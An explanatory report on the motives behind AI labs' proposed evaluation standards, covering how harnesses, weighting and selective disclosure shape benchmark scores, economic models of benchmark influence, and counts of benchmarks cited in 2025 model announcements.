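# Why AI Developers Propose New Evaluation Standards: Motives, Evidence and Safeguards

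## What an evaluation standard is and what a lab can gain from proposing one

Companies that develop large AI models, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rely on test results to show what their models can do. They also write many of the tests, pay outsiders to write others, choose which ones to keep using, and advise governments on how testing should work. An evaluation standard is any shared rule for testing models, whether a set of questions, a test procedure, a reporting format or a legal requirement. A lab that proposes one may help everyone who relies on the results, but it may also help itself. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it is doing so, because scores depend heavily on technical choices that few readers see.

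### How answers become a score

The most familiar kind of evaluation standard is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) add that a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as its shared framework. That part of the definition fits less well when a single company chooses the benchmark.

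*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides the content of a benchmark into questions, an answer key, a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and a procedure for combining the marks into one number. If a model attempts each task several times, an evaluator can average the attempts, take the majority answer, or count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts). An average measures how reliably the model succeeds, while pass@k measures whether it can succeed at least once in k attempts.

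To take a test, a model also needs a harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold". The harness is the software around the model together with its settings, including the model's tools, prompts and number of attempts. It can be as little as a prompt and a line of code that reads off the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but it does much more in a long task such as repairing a program. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that decides what the model sees, passes on its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop.

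A model can score well from memory if its training data contains test items or answers, a problem called contamination. Truong and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The usual defence is a held-out set of test items, which the evaluator keeps secret from the labs whose models it tests. The US standards institute NIST launched a testing programme on this principle in 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But the items become less secret with use, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the lab's own servers, where the lab could log them.

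An invented example shows how each choice can decide a ranking. Models A and B attempt ten public programming tasks, six short and four long. Model A is better at the short ones and wins six to five. Each later row of the table changes only one thing about this setup.

| Setting | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Ten public tasks, one attempt each, no search tool | 6 | 5 |
| Two long tasks replace two short ones | 4 | 7 |
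| A task counts if any of three attempts succeeds | 7 | 8 |
| The harness adds a tool for searching the code | 6 | 8 |
| Ten new tasks come from a held-out set | 4 | 5 |

An honest author could defend any of these settings. Model A would rank first on a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by benchmark score or user votes) under one of them, and model B would rank first under four.

Real models show the same pattern. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 openly available models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness settings, all of which appear in published evaluations. The settings differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the software read the model's written answer or picked the option to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89% across the settings. Four models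 came first under at least one setting, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places by wide margins. The other two came first once each, by one question and by three, which is still enough to put a model at the top of a chart.

An evaluator's choice of harness can also change scores considerably on long, multi-step tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, when they used the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score changed by 9.5 points when Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, replaced that harness. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model on such tasks. However, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a statistical fit for the older SWE-bench leaderboard that attributed a larger range to models (47.9 points) than to harnesses (37.6 points).

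If a better harness added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same as long as every model used that harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the variation in scores into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses, and an interaction, which is the extent to which a given harness helps some models more than others. When all models use the same harness, only the interaction can reverse a ranking. The search tool in the table is an example of an interaction, since it raises B's score and leaves A's unchanged. When each lab reports results from its own harness, the part due to harnesses also distorts the comparison.

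The size of the interaction depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an index of how well rankings agree across harnesses ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain (its interval extends up to 0.58). *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports banking-conduct tests on four models. One model ranked as the most compliant, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and as the least compliant, at 82.1%, when the model could reach the bank's policy only through search. Each test had 156 cases and the margins of error overlap, so the result supports little more than a warning about relying on one harness.

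Benchmark scores can even depend on the computing resources used for the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic's engineers describe running one of the company's models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They kept the same harness throughout and varied only the computing resources available to each task. Scores rose by 6 points between the tightest memory limits and no limits. The engineers advise scepticism about leads of under 3 points unless the test settings are public and match.

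*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, explains why no single setting is correct. The network wants scoring to be the same for every model, but it leaves open how far prompts and other settings should be standardized. Identical prompts suit some comparisons, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompts to that model and judge how much adapting is fair.

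### Four kinds of proposal

A lab has the most control when it publishes an in-house benchmark, which it writes at least partly itself and uses to score its own models. It can choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness, and it can look at its own results before deciding whether to release anything.

A lab can instead pay an outside body to build a benchmark, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The outside body writes the questions, so the lab's influence depends on the terms of the deal, above all on who may see them and their answers and who decides when to disclose the funding.

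A lab can also endorse a shared benchmark by reporting scores on it or recommending it to others, or retire it by announcing that it no longer measures anything useful. The lab can influence evaluation this way without changing any test items, because it chooses which benchmarks to endorse or retire, and when. This can become selective disclosure, where a lab publishes favourable results and withholds the others.

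Finally, a lab can propose testing rules to governments or standards bodies. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation opened a draft guide to benchmark testing for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects the centre's experience of working with leading US AI organisations, and the centre invited developers, among others, to respond. Such a rule can bind or guide everyone, including companies that never chose the lab's benchmark. It can also be harder to trace to whoever proposed it. The centre, for example, said it did not plan to publish the comments, although they might become subject to public disclosure.

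### What a lab might want

The possible motives, in no order of importance, are these:

- A lab may want to look better than its rivals. Truong and colleagues describe a high leaderboard position as a marketing tool and a signal of credibility, and a new benchmark can draw attention to a skill in which the lab's model already leads.
- It may want to raise rivals' costs. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the choice and weighting of benchmark items determine which capabilities labs invest in next. A lab whose items become the common yardstick could therefore oblige competitors to spend money on its priorities.
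- It may want to shape regulation. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. The lab's interest can then lie in a low score: Eriksson and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer understates a model's capability, for instance to avoid safety rules.
- It may want to attract investors, who read benchmark results as evidence of progress.
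- It may want the whole industry to look advanced. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that ever harder tests feed a myth of nearly human machines, from which the large technology companies profit. For this purpose it hardly matters whose model comes first.
- It may need a working test for its own safety decisions. Once several models score close to the maximum on an old benchmark, the results no longer help staff to judge whether a new model has acquired a dangerous skill.
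- It may want to supply a public good, something whose use by one party does not reduce its use by others and from which nobody can easily be excluded. Economic theory predicts too few of these from private companies, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds a prediction of too many benchmarks that flatter their makers.

Several of these can apply at once. When OpenAI released its Evals software in 2023, it invited anyone to contribute tests that exposed weaknesses in its models, and it offered early access to GPT-4 in return for good ones. Other researchers got a free tool, while OpenAI got difficult tests for its own product and credit for openness. Anthropic's advice on computing resources also has mixed consequences. Matching hardware would make everyone's comparisons sounder, but as Anthropic points out, a lab can dedicate machines to testing, which an outside evaluator cannot easily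 do. A strict hardware rule would probably burden small evaluators most, whatever the reason for proposing it.

Publishing a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a lab's motive, since any item on the list could lead to it. The lab's later conduct is better evidence. After a rival overtakes it, a lab that wanted only a favourable chart has reason to stop running the test, but a lab that uses the test for safety decisions still needs the results.

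### Opportunity, effect and intent

People arguing about these proposals often treat three separate questions as one: whether the lab had a chance to favour itself, whether the standard did favour it, and whether anyone at the lab intended this.

Author lists, funding statements, contracts and descriptions of the harness can usually establish whether there was an opportunity, because they show who wrote the items, who paid, who saw the answers and who chose the settings. Experiments such as Parupudi's estimate the size of the opportunity by measuring how far defensible choices can move a score. These experiments provide no evidence that any lab exploited it.

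Showing that a lab's interests affected its results requires a comparison. Someone can re-run the lab's test independently, check whether the lab's models rank higher on its own benchmark than on others, or build matched tests under controlled conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money, compared the scores labs reported on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. Labs could have inflated their scores, for example by letting a model answer many times and reporting the majority answer, but the two scores did not differ significantly for any of the top models in the comparison.

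That result counts against gross inflation on GPQA, but an advantage of a few points, enough to change places near the top of a leaderboard, could go unnoticed. The commonly used version has only 198 questions, and in a separate experiment Epoch AI found that averages between 74% and 80% under different prompts and settings were not statistically distinguishable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which labs frequently used nonstandard prompts and outside testers often obtained substantially lower scores. This is compatible with the GPQA result if the gap depends on how much freedom a benchmark leaves in how it is run. GPQA needs only a simple harness and leaves far less freedom than software-repair benchmarks do.

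Judging favouritism by its effect also requires a baseline. A lab's standard can rank the lab's own model first because that model is better at something important. To call the result favouritism, a critic needs another reasonable set of tasks and settings on which the model does worse, and a reason to prefer that set. Running all models under many harnesses, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, helps with the choice of settings but does not settle which tasks to include.

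Intent is the hardest to establish. Direct evidence consists of internal messages, testimony and admissions, such as the remark by Meta's former chief AI scientist that results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Indirect evidence comes from timing, or from a long run of choices that all benefit the same company. A benefit to the company does not establish intent by itself. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says that benchmark designers may pick flattering examples "intentionally or not", and a team that writes tasks from its own work could easily favour the model it uses every day without noticing.

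*Gaperon* (2025) describes how the developers of the Gaperon language models had to decide whether to remove benchmark items from their training data. They were unsure that doing so was in their interest, since they would be comparing their models with others whose makers had not done the same. They argue that the incentive matters more than whether any particular developer contaminates its data willingly. Branford and Kraft consider widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove. They hold that benchmarking can harm smaller labs and some groups of users through practices that each participant could defend. On that view, evidence that a standard favours the lab that proposed it would justify changing the standard, even if nobody ever learned the lab's motive.

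## What economic theory predicts when a lab helps write its own test

Economists rarely observe a company's motives directly, so they assume a motive, predict what a company with that motive would do, and compare the prediction with what companies do. This method cannot establish intent, but it can show when self-interest would lead a lab to slant a test, when it would lead the lab to build a good one, and which patterns in published data would distinguish the two cases.

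### A lab that can change the weights

Mark Esposito, chief economist at the data company micro1, and Liu Zhang of Harvard University address the question most directly. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, they treat a benchmark score as a public but imperfect signal of a model's quality. In simplified form:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything that raises a model's score without making the model better, such as training aimed at the test's format. Noise is chance variation, and it matters more as a benchmark ages. Once models have mastered the easier items, only the hardest ones still separate good models from better ones. Items also leak into training data. Writing new items requires scarce experts, so the cost of a useful one rises faster and faster as models improve. Esposito and Zhang favour secret items with open procedures to slow this decay, but in a simulation in *The AI Evaluation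 Ecosystem* (2026), withholding items did not always bring scores closer to user satisfaction.

A lab that pays for a new benchmark bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with rivals, customers and regulators. Let V be the benchmark's total value to society, I the amount the lab spends on it, and α the share of V that the lab captures, which is less than one. The lab stops spending when another dollar would add less than a dollar to αV, but society would gain from further spending until another dollar added less than a dollar to V. Suppose V equals 4√I, with both in millions of dollars. Society would then do best if the lab spent $4 million, but a lab that captures half the value spends $1 million, and a lab that captures a fifth spends $160,000.

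This part of the theory predicts too little testing, but says nothing about slanted tests. For those, Esposito and Zhang add a second choice, which they call influence effort. The weight of each benchmark item becomes:

weight = original weight + λ × influence effort × fit

Here λ measures how open the benchmark's design is to outside influence, and fit indicates whether the item favours what the lab's model already does well. The lab receives a reward that depends on its score, and from this it pays for real improvements, training aimed at the test, and influence. It keeps trying to influence the benchmark's weights as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra cost.

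The choice of weights can give a lab the lead without anyone falsifying a score. In an invented example, lab A's model scores 80 in coding and 60 in writing, and lab B's model scores 65 and 75. With equal weights, both average 70. If coding counts for 70% and writing for 30%, lab A gets 74 and lab B gets 68. Every ten percentage points of weight moved from writing to coding add three points to lab A's lead.

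Whether lab A tries to change the weights depends on the stakes. Moving from equal weights to 70/30 adds four points to its score. If each point is worth $1 million and the necessary influence costs $6 million, the lab leaves the weights alone. If a regulator or a large customer starts relying on the benchmark and each point becomes worth $5 million, the same effort brings in $20 million. A more open design process, represented by a higher λ, has a similar effect because the lab needs less effort to move the weights. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive grows with both the stakes and the openness to influence.

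A lab can change how much each skill counts by choosing which items to include, without touching any numerical weights. If the benchmark began with 50 coding tasks and 50 writing tasks, dropping 29 of the writing tasks would raise coding's share to about 70%. Esposito and Zhang consider this kind of selection, including decisions about when to retire items, the more common form of influence in practice. It is also harder to notice than a change of formula. Researchers have paid far less attention to how benchmarks combine items than to contamination or saturation, according to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

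The model does not specify what the weights should be, so it provides no baseline for judging whether a test unfairly favours one lab. If lab A's customers spend 70% of their time on coding, a 70/30 weighting is more informative than equal weights, which would make lab B look better than it should.

The paper's data also support only part of the theory. They come from micro1 and cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals who did paid AI training and evaluation work. The pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the assumption that hard test items are expensive, but it is not evidence about whether labs influence weights. Esposito and Zhang list the size of α as an open question.

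The company also has a stake in the answer. It supplies expert-made data and evaluation to leading AI labs and has annualised revenue above $200 million, according to *Ali Ansari*, micro1's profile of its founder. The paper recommends public programmes to recruit and pay elite evaluators, and suggests that current rates may be too low. The argument about influence does not depend on the pay data, so readers can accept it while treating that recommendation with caution.

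### Competition on a shared leaderboard

Labs also respond to weights that someone else has set. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a contest in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and writing. Each developer tries to maximise its win rate, the weighted share of head-to-head comparisons that its model wins, minus the cost of its investment. The weights therefore influence which capabilities the whole industry invests in.

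Developers may or may not become alike as a result. In one of the paper's worked examples, two capabilities have equal weight, and each developer is four times as productive as the other in one of them. Each invests only in its own strength. In another, the weights are 35% and 65%, and two developers with very different technologies end up with almost the same mix of capabilities.

Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between pairs of answers. They focused on eight categories. After removing overall differences between developers and between categories, they found that 29 of 104 developer-category combinations stayed above or below average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently did better than expected in creative writing. Developers also improved most where they were furthest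 behind. Each additional ten points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next major release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%.

Because strengths persist, a lab that hopes to influence a test can predict which items will favour its next model as well as its current one. It also needs to move the weights less when the gaps between models are narrower. In the earlier example, if lab B led by six points at equal weights, lab A would need a 70% weight on coding to draw level. If lab B led by only three points, 60% would be enough.

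Two other results weaken the incentive. The differences between developers' strengths grew at first but have since shrunk, so a lab has less to exploit. And if rivals invest in whatever the test rewards, a favourable weighting brings only a temporary lead, which the lab would have to change the test again to keep.

Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused these trends. Lagging developers might have caught up because methods spread between companies. The model also assumes developers care about win rates, whereas press releases usually report who came first.

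Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, assume that rank is what matters to developers. They prove that competition on current benchmarks generally has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing only its own effort. This is because a developer slightly behind a rival can overtake it with a little benchmark-specific training, which gives the rival reason to train as well. If the weaker developer gives up, the stronger one can save money by training less, but then the weaker one can again overtake it with little training.

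Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same small set of task-specific data before scoring it. Developers then gain little from further training of this kind, so they have no reason to do it, and under the paper's assumptions the models end up ranked by their underlying quality. In a case study, after 3,000 training steps for every model, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The study plotted five models of different sizes from a single family, Qwen2.5, so competing labs' models might be much closer in performance. The evaluator also needs permission to train each model, which a lab selling access to a closed model may not give.

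Neither paper considers an evaluator that is also a competitor. Raman and colleagues' evaluator sets the weights but has no model of its own to promote, and Chen and colleagues assume that the benchmark's designer wants a correct ranking. A lab that runs its own benchmark designs the test and also benefits when its model ranks highly. If it has given its model more test-specific training than its rivals have given theirs, it would lose by adopting tune-before-test, no matter how much the procedure improved the ranking.

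### When silence should count against a lab

A lab can also leave the test alone and choose whether to publish the result. Economic theory predicts that, under certain conditions, hiding a bad result is pointless.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may describe it vaguely but cannot lie. If the label promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the label is blank, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

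The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that everyone knows every lab has run. Suppose five labs have scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and buyers know this range but not which lab has which score. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each scored the average, 70. The labs with 90 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 60, so the lab with 70 publishes. The last two average 55, so the lab with 60 publishes, and buyers then know that the remaining lab scored 50.

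Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and buyers can tell when data are missing, they assume the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

Real benchmark results resemble this less favourable version when labs can choose among hundreds of tests, because buyers cannot tell whether a lab with no published score is hiding one or never ran the test. Suppose buyers in the five-lab example think there is an even chance that a lab never ran the test. They would credit a silent lab with about 66, the average across labs that never ran the test and labs that are hiding a low score. The labs with 60 and 50 therefore do better by staying silent than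 by publishing. The lab with 70 still publishes, so disclosure is only partial.

Buyers also have limited time. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* considers a food seller whose packaging highlights a good ingredient and makes the enriched white flour harder to notice. The order of the information matters only because reading takes time and effort. Buyers sensibly stop early, so what they learn depends on what the seller puts first. A table of selected scores at the top of a launch announcement can work the same way, even if a long appendix contains the rest.

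Some buyers will not know that a relevant test exists, so they will infer nothing when a lab doesn't publish a result. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a seller becomes less likely to disclose an undesirable feature as the share of unaware customers rises. A lab would therefore have more reason to publish a poor result on a famous mathematics benchmark than on an obscure test, such as one of medical advice in Welsh.

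Selection can even create a lead where none exists. Suppose two models are equally good on each of 200 tests, but chance produces differences between their scores with a standard deviation of three points. If one lab publishes only the ten tests on which its model did best relative to the other, it will show an average lead of about six points, even though every published number is accurate. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) deals with a related problem on leaderboards that rely on noisy comparisons, where a developer can improve its best rank by entering many variants of a model.

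Outsiders can learn the most from a lab's silence about a test when the test is well known, cheap to run and usually reported. Requiring every lab to report a short list of tests would make silence informative again, but it would also give labs more to gain from influencing which tests are on the list.

### Testing costs that weigh more on rivals

A lab can also benefit from a testing rule that does not raise its scores. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that makes production more expensive for the whole industry, including itself. The measure must burden competitors enough to let the firm charge more or sell more, and this gain must exceed the firm's own added cost. Unlike a price war, the strategy does not require the firm to lose money first in the hope of driving competitors out.

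Suppose a rule requires a $2 million test for every new model. A large lab expects $2 billion in revenue from its model, and a small lab expects $20 million, so the test costs the large lab 0.1% of revenue and the small lab 10%. If the small lab expected a profit of $1.6 million before the rule, it now expects a $400,000 loss and cancels the model. If all its customers move to the large lab, which keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit, the large lab earns an extra $6 million and is $4 million better off after paying for its own test.

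The result depends on where the customers go. If other labs attract two-thirds of them, the large lab only breaks even, and a lab in a crowded market has even less to gain. The type of cost also matters. A fixed testing fee does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a small lab that stays in the market no direct reason to raise prices. The fee helps the large lab mainly when rivals leave, never enter or release fewer models.

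A $2 million test might still be worth requiring if it prevented serious harm, so a lab's support for such a rule is far from proof of regulatory capture. Its reaction to amendments would be better evidence of its motives. An exemption for small labs is an imperfect test, since a lab concerned only with safety could oppose it because small labs' models may be dangerous too. Public funding for small labs' tests would keep the safety requirement and remove most of the competitive advantage the rule gives larger labs. Such a lab would have little reason to object to that funding, unless it had to pay for it.

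### Choosing a strict or a lenient certifier

A lab can hire or invite an outside body to test its model instead of testing it itself. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2006) studied how companies choose a standards body to endorse their technology. These bodies differ in how much weight they give to the company's interests and to users' interests. An endorsement helps the company only if users believe it, so in the model the company chooses the most lenient body that will still persuade users to adopt the technology.

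In a simplified example, a model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the lab must pick an evaluator before it knows the result. Customers already like the lab's other products, so they will buy if models that pass have an average quality of at least 60. The lab can therefore choose an evaluator that passes everything above 20, since the average between 20 and 100 is 60, and its model has an 80% chance of passing. An unknown lab's customers demand an average of 80, so that lab needs a pass mark of 60 and its model has only a 40% chance of passing.

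A lenient evaluator is therefore weak evidence that a lab has something to hide. The theory predicts that trusted labs will choose lenient evaluators because their reputation lets them, while unknown labs will submit to stricter ones and may also have to offer concessions such as lower prices. This could be a problem for the public, since the most widely used models may receive the least demanding outside tests.

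The mechanism also assumes that customers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. If they cannot, both labs will choose the evaluator that passes everyone. Customers who realise this will learn nothing from a pass, and those who do not will overestimate the models they buy. Contracts that show who can veto publication, and records of how often an evaluator has reported bad results, would help customers tell evaluators apart.

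### When self-interest produces a public good

Three changes to the assumptions behind these arguments can make an accurate, public test the profitable choice for a self-interested lab.

A lab may build a test because it needs one for its own decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. Let U be the value to the lab of knowing the truth about its models. If U alone exceeds the cost, the lab will build an accurate test even if α is zero and it captures none of the wider social value. But outsiders benefit only if the lab publishes the test, and it will do so only if publication brings it more, in credibility or in free improvements by other researchers, than it loses by helping rivals and exposing its own weaknesses. The test may also be narrow, because a lab can find out whether its new model is more dangerous than its last one without a fair comparison with other labs' models.

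The lab also needs buyers to believe the result. If buyers expect in-house scores to be four points too high, they will subtract four points from every such score. A lab that exaggerates by four points then gains nothing, and an honest lab with a true score of 70 gets credit for 66. The honest lab would pay for an outside check if it cost less than those four points were worth. This works only with buyers who know about the conflict of interest and can judge the check. It also leads the lab to buy only as much credibility as it needs, as in Lerner and Tirole's model.

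Finally, the lab may gain if the whole market grows. For example, if customers spent $10 billion a year on AI models and better testing reassured them enough to spend 5% more, a lab with 40% of the market would gain $200 million in annual revenue. If the new test also revealed a weakness and the lab lost one percentage point of market share, it would still be $95 million ahead. A lab with 4% of the market that lost one percentage point would end up $85 million behind. This argument holds only if customers are holding back because they doubt the models' quality. If impressive scores attract them whether or not the scores are accurate, the whole industry gains from flattering tests.

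Large labs are therefore the most likely to profit both from supplying a public good and from imposing a fixed cost on their rivals, so a lab's size is not evidence of which one it is pursuing.

Competition can also give labs a shared interest in stricter rules. *Gaperon* contains a small theoretical model in which each lab chooses how much benchmark data to put into its training set. A lab's benefit from this contamination depends on how far it exceeds the other labs' average, but contamination also harms the general abilities of the lab's AI model. If the harm is large enough, every lab abstains without any rule. Otherwise, all labs can end up contaminating to the same level. No lab then has an advantage, but all their AI models are worse, so every lab would be better off under an enforceable ban. A lab that proposed such a ban would be acting in both its own interest and its rivals'.

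### Predictions that data could refute

Each of these arguments implies a pattern that researchers could look for in scores, announcements and policy positions.

| Argument | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs influence weights and items | A lab's models rank higher on its own benchmarks than on outside tests of the same skills, especially where sales or regulation depend on the score | No average difference, or a difference unrelated to the stakes |
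| Rivals catch up on whatever a test rewards | A lab's lead on its own benchmark shrinks, and the lab drops the benchmark sooner after losing first place | Labs go on reporting the benchmark just as often after losing the lead |
| Silence hides bad results | When outsiders run a well-known test that a lab left out, its model scores worse than those of labs that reported | Unreported scores are as good as reported ones |
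| Testing rules raise rivals' costs | Large labs support high fixed testing costs but oppose subsidies for small labs' tests | Large labs support the rule and the subsidy |
| Labs choose the most lenient credible certifier | Labs with strong reputations use less strict evaluators than unknown labs do | Strong reputations go with stricter evaluators |
| Labs need accurate tests themselves | Labs keep using and publishing safety tests on which their own models do badly | Publication stops when the results become unfavourable |

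A careful study would have to rule out innocent explanations for some of these patterns. Unintended favouritism, for example, would produce the pattern in the first row. A lab may also drop a benchmark because every leading model now scores close to the maximum, rather than because its own model is losing. To distinguish these two reasons, researchers would need to check whether, among benchmarks with scores equally close to the maximum, labs dropped the ones they were losing sooner than the ones they were winning.

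## Counts of the benchmarks labs write and the scores they advertise

Several of these predictions depend on things an outsider can check: which benchmarks labs mention when they release a model, who wrote those benchmarks, and whether the advertised scores are accurate. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected data on the first two. They went through the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark they found. The models came from 11 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Of the 139 releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231.

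### Many benchmarks, few in common

Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was mentioned most often, in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most mentioned benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements would often find few scores in common.

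The announcements overlap more than these figures show, because 74.5% of them included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Some of the fragmentation is also legitimate, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a lab that sells only a text model has no use for a video benchmark.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their best evidence is how labs label the tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A lab can therefore use the same test to support different claims about its models.

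Labs also kept using a benchmark after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

The study cannot show whether labs left out their bad results. Showing this would require a list of the tests each lab ran but did not mention, or an outsider to run the missing ones. The data could be equally fragmented whether each lab picked the tests most relevant to its customers or its ten best scores.

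### Benchmarks written by the lab under test

Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 (about 16%) were in-house, including ten from OpenAI. At most 36 of the 146 benchmarks that only one lab mentioned can be in-house, so someone else created at least 110 of them. Labs that want a favourable set of results can usually find one among other people's tests, without the expense of writing their own.

Baack and colleagues also found that 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers mentioned, the industry share was 64.5%. These figures overstate the labs' role because "industry" includes any company. They are also shares of authors rather than benchmarks, so a test with hundreds of authors counts far more than a test with five.

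Baack and colleagues describe in-house benchmarks as a growing practice, since 52.8% of the 36 in-house benchmarks in their sample date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. About 29% of the benchmarks from 2025 were in-house, compared with only about 10% of the older ones. However, the data come from a single year of announcements, so the difference may not reflect growth. If labs tend to abandon their own benchmarks after a year or so, while the best academic ones stay in use, the older group would contain few in-house tests even if labs had always written them at the same rate. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that one year of data cannot reveal broader trends, so their claim of growth needs a second year of data to support it.

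The study is also limited to press releases and company blogs. It leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which labs usually report safety tests. Its finding that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with matters such as social bias or resistance to malicious instructions therefore describes what labs advertise, and they may test much more. A single author sorted the benchmarks by skill, although the others reviewed the results. The paper discloses that Bohacek previously worked for Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the companies in the sample. The dataset is public, so readers can recount the benchmarks attributed to Google or OpenAI.

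### Whether the advertised scores are accurate

A lab could also mislead readers by publishing a false score. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison found no significant gaps. It used GPQA Diamond, the most common version of the test, and covered one model from each of eight developers, choosing each developer's best performer among the models Epoch had tested itself.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
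|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error of its own measurement, which ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points. A result above about 2 or below about −2 would have been statistically significant. The largest was 1, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a third of the time.

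With errors of this size, the test could detect an overstated score only if the overstatement reached roughly four to six points. The largest positive gap, 2.8 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is below that threshold, so it neither supports nor contradicts the former chief AI scientist's remark about fudged results. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. When pooled, the other seven developers' figures average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a combined standard error of roughly one point. This is consistent with a small upward bias across the industry, but not with widespread inflation of five points or more on this benchmark.

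Epoch's comparison tests for misreporting, while the counts by Baack and colleagues concern selection, so the two results are compatible. GPQA Diamond also ranked second in popularity among the 231, so a lab would expect to be caught if it misreported its score. Accurate reporting there is therefore little evidence of accurate reporting on an obscure benchmark that no outsider has run.

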